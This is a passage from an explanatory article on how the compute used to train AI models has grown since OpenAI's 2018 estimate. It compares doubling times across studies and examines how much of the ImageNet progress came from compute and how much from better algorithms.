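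The older estimates are much less certain because computers varied more in design and many papers left out details of the machines they used. OpenAI rebuilt some of the old models in software so that a program could count their operations, but it aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. The length of the period limits the effect of these errors on the trend. A two-year doubling time from 1959 to 2012 means about 26 doublings. A tenfold error at one end would add or remove about three, which would still put the doubling time between about 1.8 and 2.3 years.

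OpenAI also observed that the booms and busts in the history of AI, including the "AI winters" when funding and interest collapsed, seemed to have had little effect on the compute used to train models. The evidence is thin. Ten papers over 53 years is about one every five years, so a slump of several years could easily fall between two points. The series also covers only systems that learn from data, so it leaves out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which OpenAI acknowledged had attracted substantial investment in the earlier era.

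## Did the 3.4-month doubling time hold?

The 3.4-month doubling time did not hold. The compute behind the largest models kept growing after OpenAI published its chart in 2018, but since then it has doubled every five to eight months, depending on which systems are compared. At first it barely grew. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov (2021), who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. With a doubling every 3.4 months, it would have taken more than 500 times as much.

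### A larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used in 2018. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable product. Citation counts were less useful for papers from 2020 onwards, which were still too recent to have many, so the team chose among those by judgement.

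They left out a few systems that used very little compute for their time, such as programs for poker and the card game Hanabi. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted each trend line 1,000 times, each time using a random sample of the systems and multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
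| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all types | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 "regular-scale" | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 "large-scale" | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first row agrees fairly well with the two-year doubling that OpenAI found for older systems. Whether the modern period starts in 2010 or 2012 matters little, since the overall doubling time is 5.6 months with the earlier date and 5.7 months with the later one.

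The third row is more speculative. Sevilla and colleagues argued that AlphaGo, the Go program of late 2015, began a separate line of very large projects at big companies. These projects used 10 to 100 times the compute of other systems according to the paper's abstract, and 100 to 1,000 times according to its conclusion. The researchers first picked the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a statistical cut-off that gave the same division. A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time.

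They explained this by cost, citing rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, although GPT-3 took more compute. If those estimates are even roughly right, AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive for its time and is therefore a poor basis for a trend.

### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets. The large-scale figures in the first and last rows start in September 2015.

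| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

The later study had 31 systems from OpenAI's period, about twice as many as OpenAI, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months. So OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main reason the two studies' overall estimates differed. But the interval for those 31 systems runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so the data up to 2017 could not rule out a doubling time of six months.

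The longer period made more difference. Adding the next four years raises the doubling time to 5.7 months. This is odd, since one would expect the figure for the whole period to lie between those for its two parts, and compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first part and every 4.5 months in the second.

The explanation is that the two separately fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, one-twentieth as much. The AlphaGo systems were far larger than most systems before or just after them. They came near the end of OpenAI's short series, where a few high points steepen a fitted line the most. In a series that runs to 2022, they are near the middle, where they raise the line without making it much steeper.

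They also came from game playing, the field with the least regular growth. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. For 13 game-playing systems, the uncertainty interval was so wide that it included falling compute.

The authors suggested that either a single trend slowed after 2017, or the large-scale systems split off in late 2015 while everything else continued as before. They preferred the second interpretation because it fitted the years after 2017 better and because companies had sharply increased their spending on a few projects. It is also more plausible, since a single trend would need a twentyfold drop at the end of 2017. But it doesn't explain why, even without the large-scale systems, the first line ends about five times higher than the second one begins.

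### Does the slope depend on the sample?

When Sevilla and colleagues posted a summary on the online forum LessWrong, a reader with the username StellaAthena objected to the separate trend line for large-scale models. To the reader, it looked as if they had taken a handful of the most expensive models from each year and relabeled them. The reader asked why models such as Turing NLG and GShard weren't on the list, and suspected that a slightly different sample could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions".

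Sevilla replied that the selection was half intuition and half convenience, and named 13 systems that could reasonably be classified either way. He stood by the distinction because budgets for some flagship models had jumped around 2016. He also said that excluding different papers had made little difference.

The authors later tested other cut-offs for large-scale systems. Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations increased the number of these systems from 20 to 32. The doubling time for training compute rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months for large-scale systems and from 6.0 to 6.7 months for the rest.

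So the slopes don't depend much on the threshold, but this only partly settles whether the highest points are a separate group, since the highest points in any scattered data will form a line above the rest. The choice of periods matters more than the choice of threshold. Dividing the data at 2016 gives doubling times of 5.3 months for all systems before that date and 5.9 months for regular-scale systems after it. Dividing at December 2017 gives 4.5 and 4.2 months for regular-scale systems.

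Collecting more data gives a better test. In 2024 Epoch AI, which continued the project, had three times as many estimates and found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.9 months. This is very close to the earlier result, although the new sample included most of the old one.

The growth rate for the largest models depends more on which systems are included. Epoch AI now defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at their release, and found that growth in their training compute had slowed around 2018. After the slowdown, frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year (doubling every 5.8 months) without AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, and 3.3-fold a year (doubling every 7.0 months) with them. Epoch AI left the two out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and because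 they "single-handedly warp the trend". StellaAthena's worry therefore seems justified for the few largest models, but not for the average over many systems.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments had used far less compute than was available. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, researchers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

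### Extending OpenAI's line to 2025

On OpenAI's figures AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. From then to June 2025 is 92 months, or 27 doublings at 3.4 months each:

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^(92 / 3.4) = about 2 × 10^31 FLOP

The largest training run with a published Epoch AI estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The extended line, at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is therefore about 40,000 times too high. Some company may have done a bigger run in secret, but not one of 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to 20 million H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, they would need more than 30 years to do that many operations.

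The growth that did happen, from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, was about 3,300-fold. That is 11.7 doublings in 92 months, or one every 7.9 months. This figure again depends on AlphaGo Zero, so it helps to try other starting points:

| Starting point | Predicted for June 2025 at 3.4 months | Predicted at 5.7 months | Doubling time that leads to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 2 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^25 | 5.1 months |
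| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^28 | 7.9 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.7 months |

Projections that use a 3.4-month doubling time are off by a factor of at least 150 from every starting point. Sevilla and colleagues' 5.7-month doubling time works very well from GPT-3, but its projections are about 20 times too high from AlphaGo Zero and 8 times too low from AlexNet. It describes the average pace well but is a much weaker guide to any single model.

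### What is known about training compute in 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which means it has doubled roughly every five months. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth for notable models of all kinds since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling about every six months.

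These rates describe the years up to early 2025 better than the period since. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have done larger runs without publishing enough information to estimate their size. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Its database has grown to more than 3,700 models, but adding smaller models doesn't make up for missing data on the largest ones.

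In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models, a shortage of chips, the difficulty of building large clusters and limits on budgets as possible reasons why training compute had grown slowly in their large-scale trend. Secrecy is a much bigger problem now that the leading developers have stopped describing how they train their models.

There is also evidence that the best model is no longer always the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the model before it, a first for OpenAI's GPT models. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

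### Why one training run is a poorer gauge than in 2018

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers improve the model with selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Epoch AI says that until recently most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

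This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new methods reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. Total compute falls by about nine-tenths, so a chart of training compute would show a decline despite the progress.

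Developers can't keep saving compute this way indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so an analyst estimating compute from the hardware has to guess a second utilisation figure. If a larger model writes training examples for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the larger model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. This problem didn't arise for AlphaGo Zero in OpenAI's 2018 chart, because AlphaGo Zero generated its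 own games.

Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of released models with total spending on research compute at three companies. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from filings the companies made before going public.

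| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of all operations may be somewhat higher. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

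Sevilla and colleagues counted only final training runs because papers rarely report the compute used for experiments. But the share of compute that goes to final runs can change, which distorts the trend. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

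Answering users' queries takes compute too, and a reasoning model can use more of it to get a better answer. Two systems with identical training runs can therefore perform differently if one has longer to work on each problem. This mattered less when comparing models' abilities in 2018.

### Counting chips, power and data centres

Because companies reveal so little about individual models, analysts increasingly measure the hardware. Data centres are hard to hide, and chipmakers report their sales to investors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Each had to have suitable AI chips on a single campus and be at least 1% as fast as the fastest system at the time.

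The speed of systems that were among the ten fastest when they started operating grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion, need 9 gigawatts and be about as fast as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 combined.

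Newer counts give similar rates:

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 9 months |
| Power demand of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | about a year |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023 to 2025 | about 6 months |
| Worldwide capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 9 months |

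The last row is from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which dates the finding to October 2026. None of these quantities doubled every 3.4 months. New capacity came closest in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates it grew at roughly sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months.

Until 2025, training compute grew faster than the speed of the leading systems. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and those systems become 2.5 times faster each year, the remaining factor of 1.8 has to come from longer runs, better utilisation, number formats with fewer bits or training across several sites. Longer runs alone couldn't sustain that growth, because a one-month run would have to grow to about 19 months in five years.

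The new measures also have gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's worldwide totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The record for the largest data centre is a series of only nine points. Epoch AI's published table also still contains seven rows labelled "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeat the figures for a Google site in Omaha, though they don't affect the record.

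Power and spending are also imperfect measures of compute. OpenAI reported that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That capacity roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about fourfold because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Spending can overstate growth in compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute.

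Chip counts can still show how large a training run could be. A run on 200,000 H100s for 90 days at a third of their peak speed would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. By late May 2026 the largest data centre, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions. That is close to what fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have reached by then. But chip counts don't show whether a company used its chips for one long training run, thousands of experiments or its customers' queries.

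## How much of the ImageNet gain came from compute, and how much from better algorithms?

More compute and better algorithms contributed about equally to the fall in ImageNet error. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compared AlexNet with later networks, and in four of these comparisons, algorithms accounted for 41% to 71% of the improvement.

The two best-known studies seem to disagree much more. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues found that halving the error takes hundreds of times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Both can be right, because the first study estimates the compute needed to improve on a result, while the second tracks how the compute needed to match an old result changed over time.

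In this literature, "algorithms" includes the design of the network, the method for adjusting its weights, and nearly anything else that improves results without more operations or data. One method has higher algorithmic efficiency than another if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance.

### How Thompson and colleagues gathered their data

Thompson and colleagues searched arXiv and other sources for papers that reported results on particular tests, and found 1,058. The papers covered image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). They went through the papers by hand and noted each model's score, its size, how much arithmetic it needed and the hardware that trained it. If a paper named a chip but not its speed, they looked for it in manufacturers' data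 or on Wikipedia.

Most papers gave too little detail about compute. Of the 166 ImageNet models in the 2020 version, 62 had a usable operation count and 43 had usable hardware details. For CIFAR-10, the smaller image test, only 3 of 91 models had an operation count and none had hardware details. The researchers therefore dropped CIFAR-10, the related CIFAR-100 and a speech-recognition test.

Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in July 2022 to cover 1,527 papers and 785 models. Only 194 of the models, about a quarter, had at least one usable measure of compute. The researchers dropped six tests this time: the same three as before, plus face detection, image generation and pose estimation. More than half of the 194 models were for ImageNet, so the ImageNet results are better supported than the others.

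The 2020 version used two measures. The first was the number of arithmetic operations needed to run one image through the network (one network pass). If a paper gave only the number of parameters, the researchers estimated the operations from that. The conversion is rough because some convolutional networks reuse their weights much more than others. This measure also doesn't include the length of training, so a network trained on the data 90 times counts the same as one trained on it 10 times.

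The second measure was hardware burden, which is the number of processors times the speed of each times the training time. This is OpenAI's hardware method without the correction for utilisation, so it overstates the number of operations performed.

### The ImageNet fit

Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to 51 ImageNet models on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.11 × log₁₀(operations per pass)

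The error here is top-1 error, which allows the program one guess. With a slope of −0.11, tenfold compute removes about 22% of the remaining error. To halve the error, compute has to grow by a factor *r* for which *r* to the power −0.11 equals one half:

r = 2^(1 / 0.11) = about 2^9 = about 500

The exponent of 9 has a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9, so the factor could range from about 130 to 15,000.

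Compute explained 43% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. This figure measures how closely the models cluster around the fitted line, not the share of progress that compute caused. The fit can be loose even if compute is the only thing that improves results over time.

The researchers then added the year of publication to the equation as a stand-in for better algorithms. This explained a further 12% of the variance and left the slope for compute unchanged. Each year lowered the logarithm of the error by 0.04. On this estimate, three years of better algorithms lowered it by 0.12, about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

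Thompson and colleagues also argued from theory that deep learning was bound to need a lot of compute. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, for example, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million ImageNet images. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of examples, so if the parameters have to keep pace with the examples, compute grows at least with the square of the number of examples. In statistical theory, the typical error of a prediction falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and 16 times the compute.

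The measured factor of 500 is far above the theoretical 16, and the researchers took this as a sign that much better methods were possible. But the theoretical figure is a rough lower bound for the error of a numerical prediction, and classification error may not behave the same way.

### What the 2022 revision changed

| | 2020 version | July 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 1,058 | 1,527 |
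| ImageNet models in the main fit | 51 | 80 |
| Measure of compute in the main fit | Operations per network pass | Operations in the whole training run |
| Slope | −0.11 | −0.082 |
| Variance explained by compute | 43% | 71% |
| Further variance explained by the year | 12% | 11% |
| Compute needed to halve the error | about 500 times | about 4,700 times |
| Three years of better algorithms | 10 times the compute | 10 times the compute |
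| Best top-1 error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Extra compute needed for 5% error | 100,000 times | 567 times |

Thompson and colleagues estimated that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, because they rounded the slope to −0.08. The slope in their table, −0.082, gives about 4,700 times.

The additional models are a more likely reason for the factor's rise from 500 to 4,700 than the change of measure. When the revision also measured the new data by operations per pass, the exponent was 12.2, almost the same as for whole training runs. Either way, such a large increase indicates how uncertain these estimates are.

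In the revision, unlike in the first version, adding the year changed the slope for compute, from −0.082 to −0.065. Some of the apparent effect of compute was therefore an effect of time. With the year held fixed, halving the error would take more than 40,000 times as much compute.

This second equation can be used to divide a typical gain between compute and algorithms. Suppose that compute grows 10,000-fold in seven years, which is within the range for the growth from AlexNet to NoisyStudent. The extra compute alone would cut the error by 45%, and seven years of better algorithms alone would cut it by 30%. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little over three-fifths of the combined gain.

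### The projection for 5% error

The last row of the table seems to contradict the rows above it. Halving the error had become about nine times more expensive, yet the extra compute for a 5% error had fallen from 100,000 times to 567 times. Part of the reason is that the best error was already lower in 2022. The main reason is that both projections seem to use the hardware-burden fit, in which the exponent fell from about 14 to 10.8:

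(11.5 / 5)^14 = about 100,000

(9.0 / 5)^10.8 = about 570

The 2020 fit for hardware burden used only 13 ImageNet models. With the exponent of 9 from the main fit, the increase in compute would have been about 1,800-fold instead of 100,000-fold. The 2022 fit probably mixes hardware burden with operation counts. It uses 104 ImageNet models, but only 36 had usable hardware details, and adding the models that had only an operation count brings the total to 105.

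Within two years, the revision showed that the original projection had overestimated the compute needed by a factor of at least three. Under the 2020 fit, lowering the error from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken about 30 times as much compute. But the 2020 version put the compute for 11.5% at about 10^23 FLOP, and the revision gave about the same figure for 9.0%. Both figures are rounded to a power of ten, so the real increase could have been up to tenfold. The overestimate isn't surprising, because the fit didn't include the year and so made no allowance for better algorithms.

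Thompson and colleagues estimated that reducing the ImageNet error to 5% would take about 10^26 FLOP and cost around $1 billion. They called the cost of the targets in their table prohibitive and didn't expect anyone to pay it. Developers have since used more compute than that, with Epoch AI estimating about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. This shows that the compute was affordable, but Grok 4 is a language model, so whether a run of that size would bring the ImageNet error down to 5% is still an open question.

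The error rate may not keep falling with more compute, because the labels also limit it. Contest winners got below 5% error in 2015, but they had five guesses for each image. With only one guess, a program has to choose between several reasonable answers far more often. A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't account for this limit, so the projection of 10^33 FLOP for a 1% error rate means very little.

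### The cost of matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed so that they would not have to compare different scores. They retrained AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. The original AlexNet had reached 83.6% in the contest.

They trained 15 networks in all, mostly with example programs from PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks. The networks included VGG, GoogLeNet, several ResNets, and MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families designed to need little computing. They used the suggested settings with few changes. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet, they got the figures from its developers. The calculation for each network was:

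compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes needed to match AlexNet

AlexNet took 90 passes over the training images at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same, so training AlexNet took (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44 times as many operations.

The table shows the networks that held the record for a time. Each number says how many times less was needed than for AlexNet.

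| Network | Passes over the data | Operations per pass | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it took less total compute to reach the same accuracy. The compute required for that accuracy fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

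Hernandez and Brown credited the gain mainly to five things: sparser networks, which leave out many of the possible connections; batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training; residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it; automatic searches for good designs; and a better choice of network size. They tested some of these ideas separately but relied mostly on less direct evidence.

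The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the other 28 passes added only 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. The result also depends on how the size of the corrections shrinks during training. With the old schedule, many later networks matched AlexNet at exactly the moment when the corrections became ten times smaller. Hernandez and Brown switched to a smoother schedule, which often made the measured gain two to four times larger.

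The calculation covers only the final training run, so it omits the compute used in the automatic search that found EfficientNet's design. Thompson and colleagues counted the compute for such searches, while Erdil and Besiroglu left out every model that involved one. This difference alone could change how efficient some of the newest networks look.

There is less evidence for other tasks. Matching ResNet-50 took a tenth of the compute after four years, a halving about every 17 months. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute after about a year, but the same research group made both.

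The paper reports its largest gain in translation, where the Transformer matches Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute. This figure looks doubtful because it relies on a value of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, which the paper attributes to OpenAI's post *AI and compute*. The post actually gave 0.085 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, which would reduce the gain to about 11 times.

### Combining algorithms with hardware

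If researchers have more compute and can do more with each operation, the two gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown took the growth of 300,000 times in the largest training runs and multiplied it by 25, the gain in efficiency up to 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

They called the result the growth in effective compute, an estimate of how much more compute a team would have needed in 2018 to get the same results with 2012 methods.

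They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest, with good reason. It combines the 300,000 from AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, with the 25 from small networks that classified photographs. For Go, their only comparison was between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which covered about a year and showed a much faster gain.

Hernandez and Brown thought that 25 was probably too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that enlarging DQN, the Atari program, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily take 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Gains of this kind may be very large, but they are nearly impossible to measure because nobody would pay for the comparison.

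### Why both studies can be right

To combine the two results, suppose AlexNet needed 1 unit of compute in 2012. By 2019, reaching the same accuracy took 1/44 of a unit. According to the first version of Thompson and colleagues' fit, halving AlexNet's error with 2012 methods would have taken about 500 units. If better algorithms had also cut that figure by a factor of 44, halving the error would still have taken about 11 units in 2019.

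So a company that wants a program as good as AlexNet can train one with much less compute than AlexNet took, even while laboratories trying to beat everyone else need more compute for each new record.

Thompson and colleagues are the more pessimistic, even though they estimate faster progress in algorithms. They find a tenfold gain in three years, while halving the compute needed every 16 months gives less than fivefold over the same period. They are pessimistic because even a fast gain in efficiency reduces the error only slightly. With compute held fixed, their 2020 equation implies that better algorithms would take about 7.5 years to halve the error, and the 2022 version implies nearly 14 years.

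The network VGG ended up clearly more accurate than AlexNet, so it counts as progress in a chart of the best results. But Hernandez and Brown found that it needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by their measure of algorithmic efficiency it was a step backwards.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu set out to divide the gain directly. They extended Thompson and colleagues' data and worked with 124 models, taking at most three from each paper. They excluded retrained versions of old networks, because modern software might have improved them without anyone noticing. Their formula for top-1 accuracy is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

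accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't exceed 100%. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 61%.

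The formula represents better algorithms by letting *C* rise with the year even if compute stays the same. Each year adds 0.159 to *C*, as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159 / 0.154), or 2.8. That would double effective compute every eight months. The paper's own estimate is nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The year term in *D* is small and not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that better algorithms reduced the need for images.

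The share of the gain credited to each factor depends on the order in which one changes them. For example, one can start with AlexNet's year, compute and data, then switch to the later network's year, then its compute, then its data. Switching compute first gives different shares. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the shares over all six possible orders, a method known as Shapley values.

| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
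|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |

The first two networks used the same training images as AlexNet. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 came later, and their developers used much more compute and extra images, so algorithms account for a smaller share of the gain. This is probably the best available answer for ImageNet, but the ratio isn't fixed, because it depends on how fast compute grew between the two networks being compared.

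### How fast are algorithms improving?

The estimates for ImageNet look quite different, but the interval in the last ImageNet row is wide enough to include the other two.

| Source | Task | Doubling time of efficiency | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 16 months | about 5 times |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet top-1 error | about 11 months | 10 times |
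| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 9 months (4 to 25) | 16 times |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews work on many kinds of computing problems. Better algorithms often helped as much as doubling the available compute every one to two years, although progress stalled in some areas.

Estimates for language models are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing Ho and colleagues (2024), assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, or doubles every seven to eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. The paper examines how countries could check that others were keeping to limits on AI training, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of computing hardware, or a large amount from the start.

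### Do better algorithms depend on scale?

Using a single growth rate for efficiency means assuming that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Some improvements do, but others help only when there is a lot of compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain the point with ordinary computer programs. Suppose one program takes 1,000 × *N* steps to process *N* items and another takes *N* × *N*. The second is faster for lists of fewer than 1,000 items and slower for longer ones. While computers could handle only short lists, nobody had a reason to use the first program. Once computers could handle longer lists, switching to it would look like an improvement in algorithms, even though the extra compute made the switch worthwhile.

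Something similar seems to happen with neural networks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Karpathy added modern techniques to a small convolutional network from 1989. He more than halved its error rate without more data or compute, so those techniques helped even at a tiny scale. But a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that does very well in large systems, performed poorly when he tried it with the same amount of compute.

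The factor of 44 was measured at AlexNet's level of accuracy, where an algorithm that works best in large networks gets little credit. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the pace of progress in Hernandez and Brown's study could vary by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the target was easy or hard. The old network needs only a little extra compute to reach an easy target, so the new one saves little, but the old network might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target.

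Hernandez and Brown had worried about this, and were reassured to find that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved about as quickly (every 16 months) as the compute needed to reach ResNet-50's (every 17 months). This is a weak test, because each measurement starts from the network that set the accuracy level, so neither shows how much compute AlexNet would have needed to match ResNet-50.

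If many gains depend on scale, the credit can't be divided cleanly, because the algorithm would have produced no gain without the compute. Averaging over the different orders in which compute and algorithms could be added is a reasonable convention for dividing the joint gain, but it doesn't show which of the two caused it. Scale dependence also matters for forecasts, because rapid progress at the largest scale wouldn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for small training runs at the same rate.

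### What published papers can't show

Regressions can only use the models that researchers chose to publish. A laboratory that trains an expensive network and gets a poor result usually does not write a paper about it. Costly failures are therefore missing from the data, which makes extra compute look more reliable than it is.

Including only models with usable details creates another selection effect. Researchers who design small networks, such as MobileNet, have a strong reason to report how few operations their networks need, while those who want the highest score have less reason to report operation counts. This may fill the low-compute end of the chart with unusually efficient designs, which would make compute look less important. It is hard to say which of the two effects is larger.

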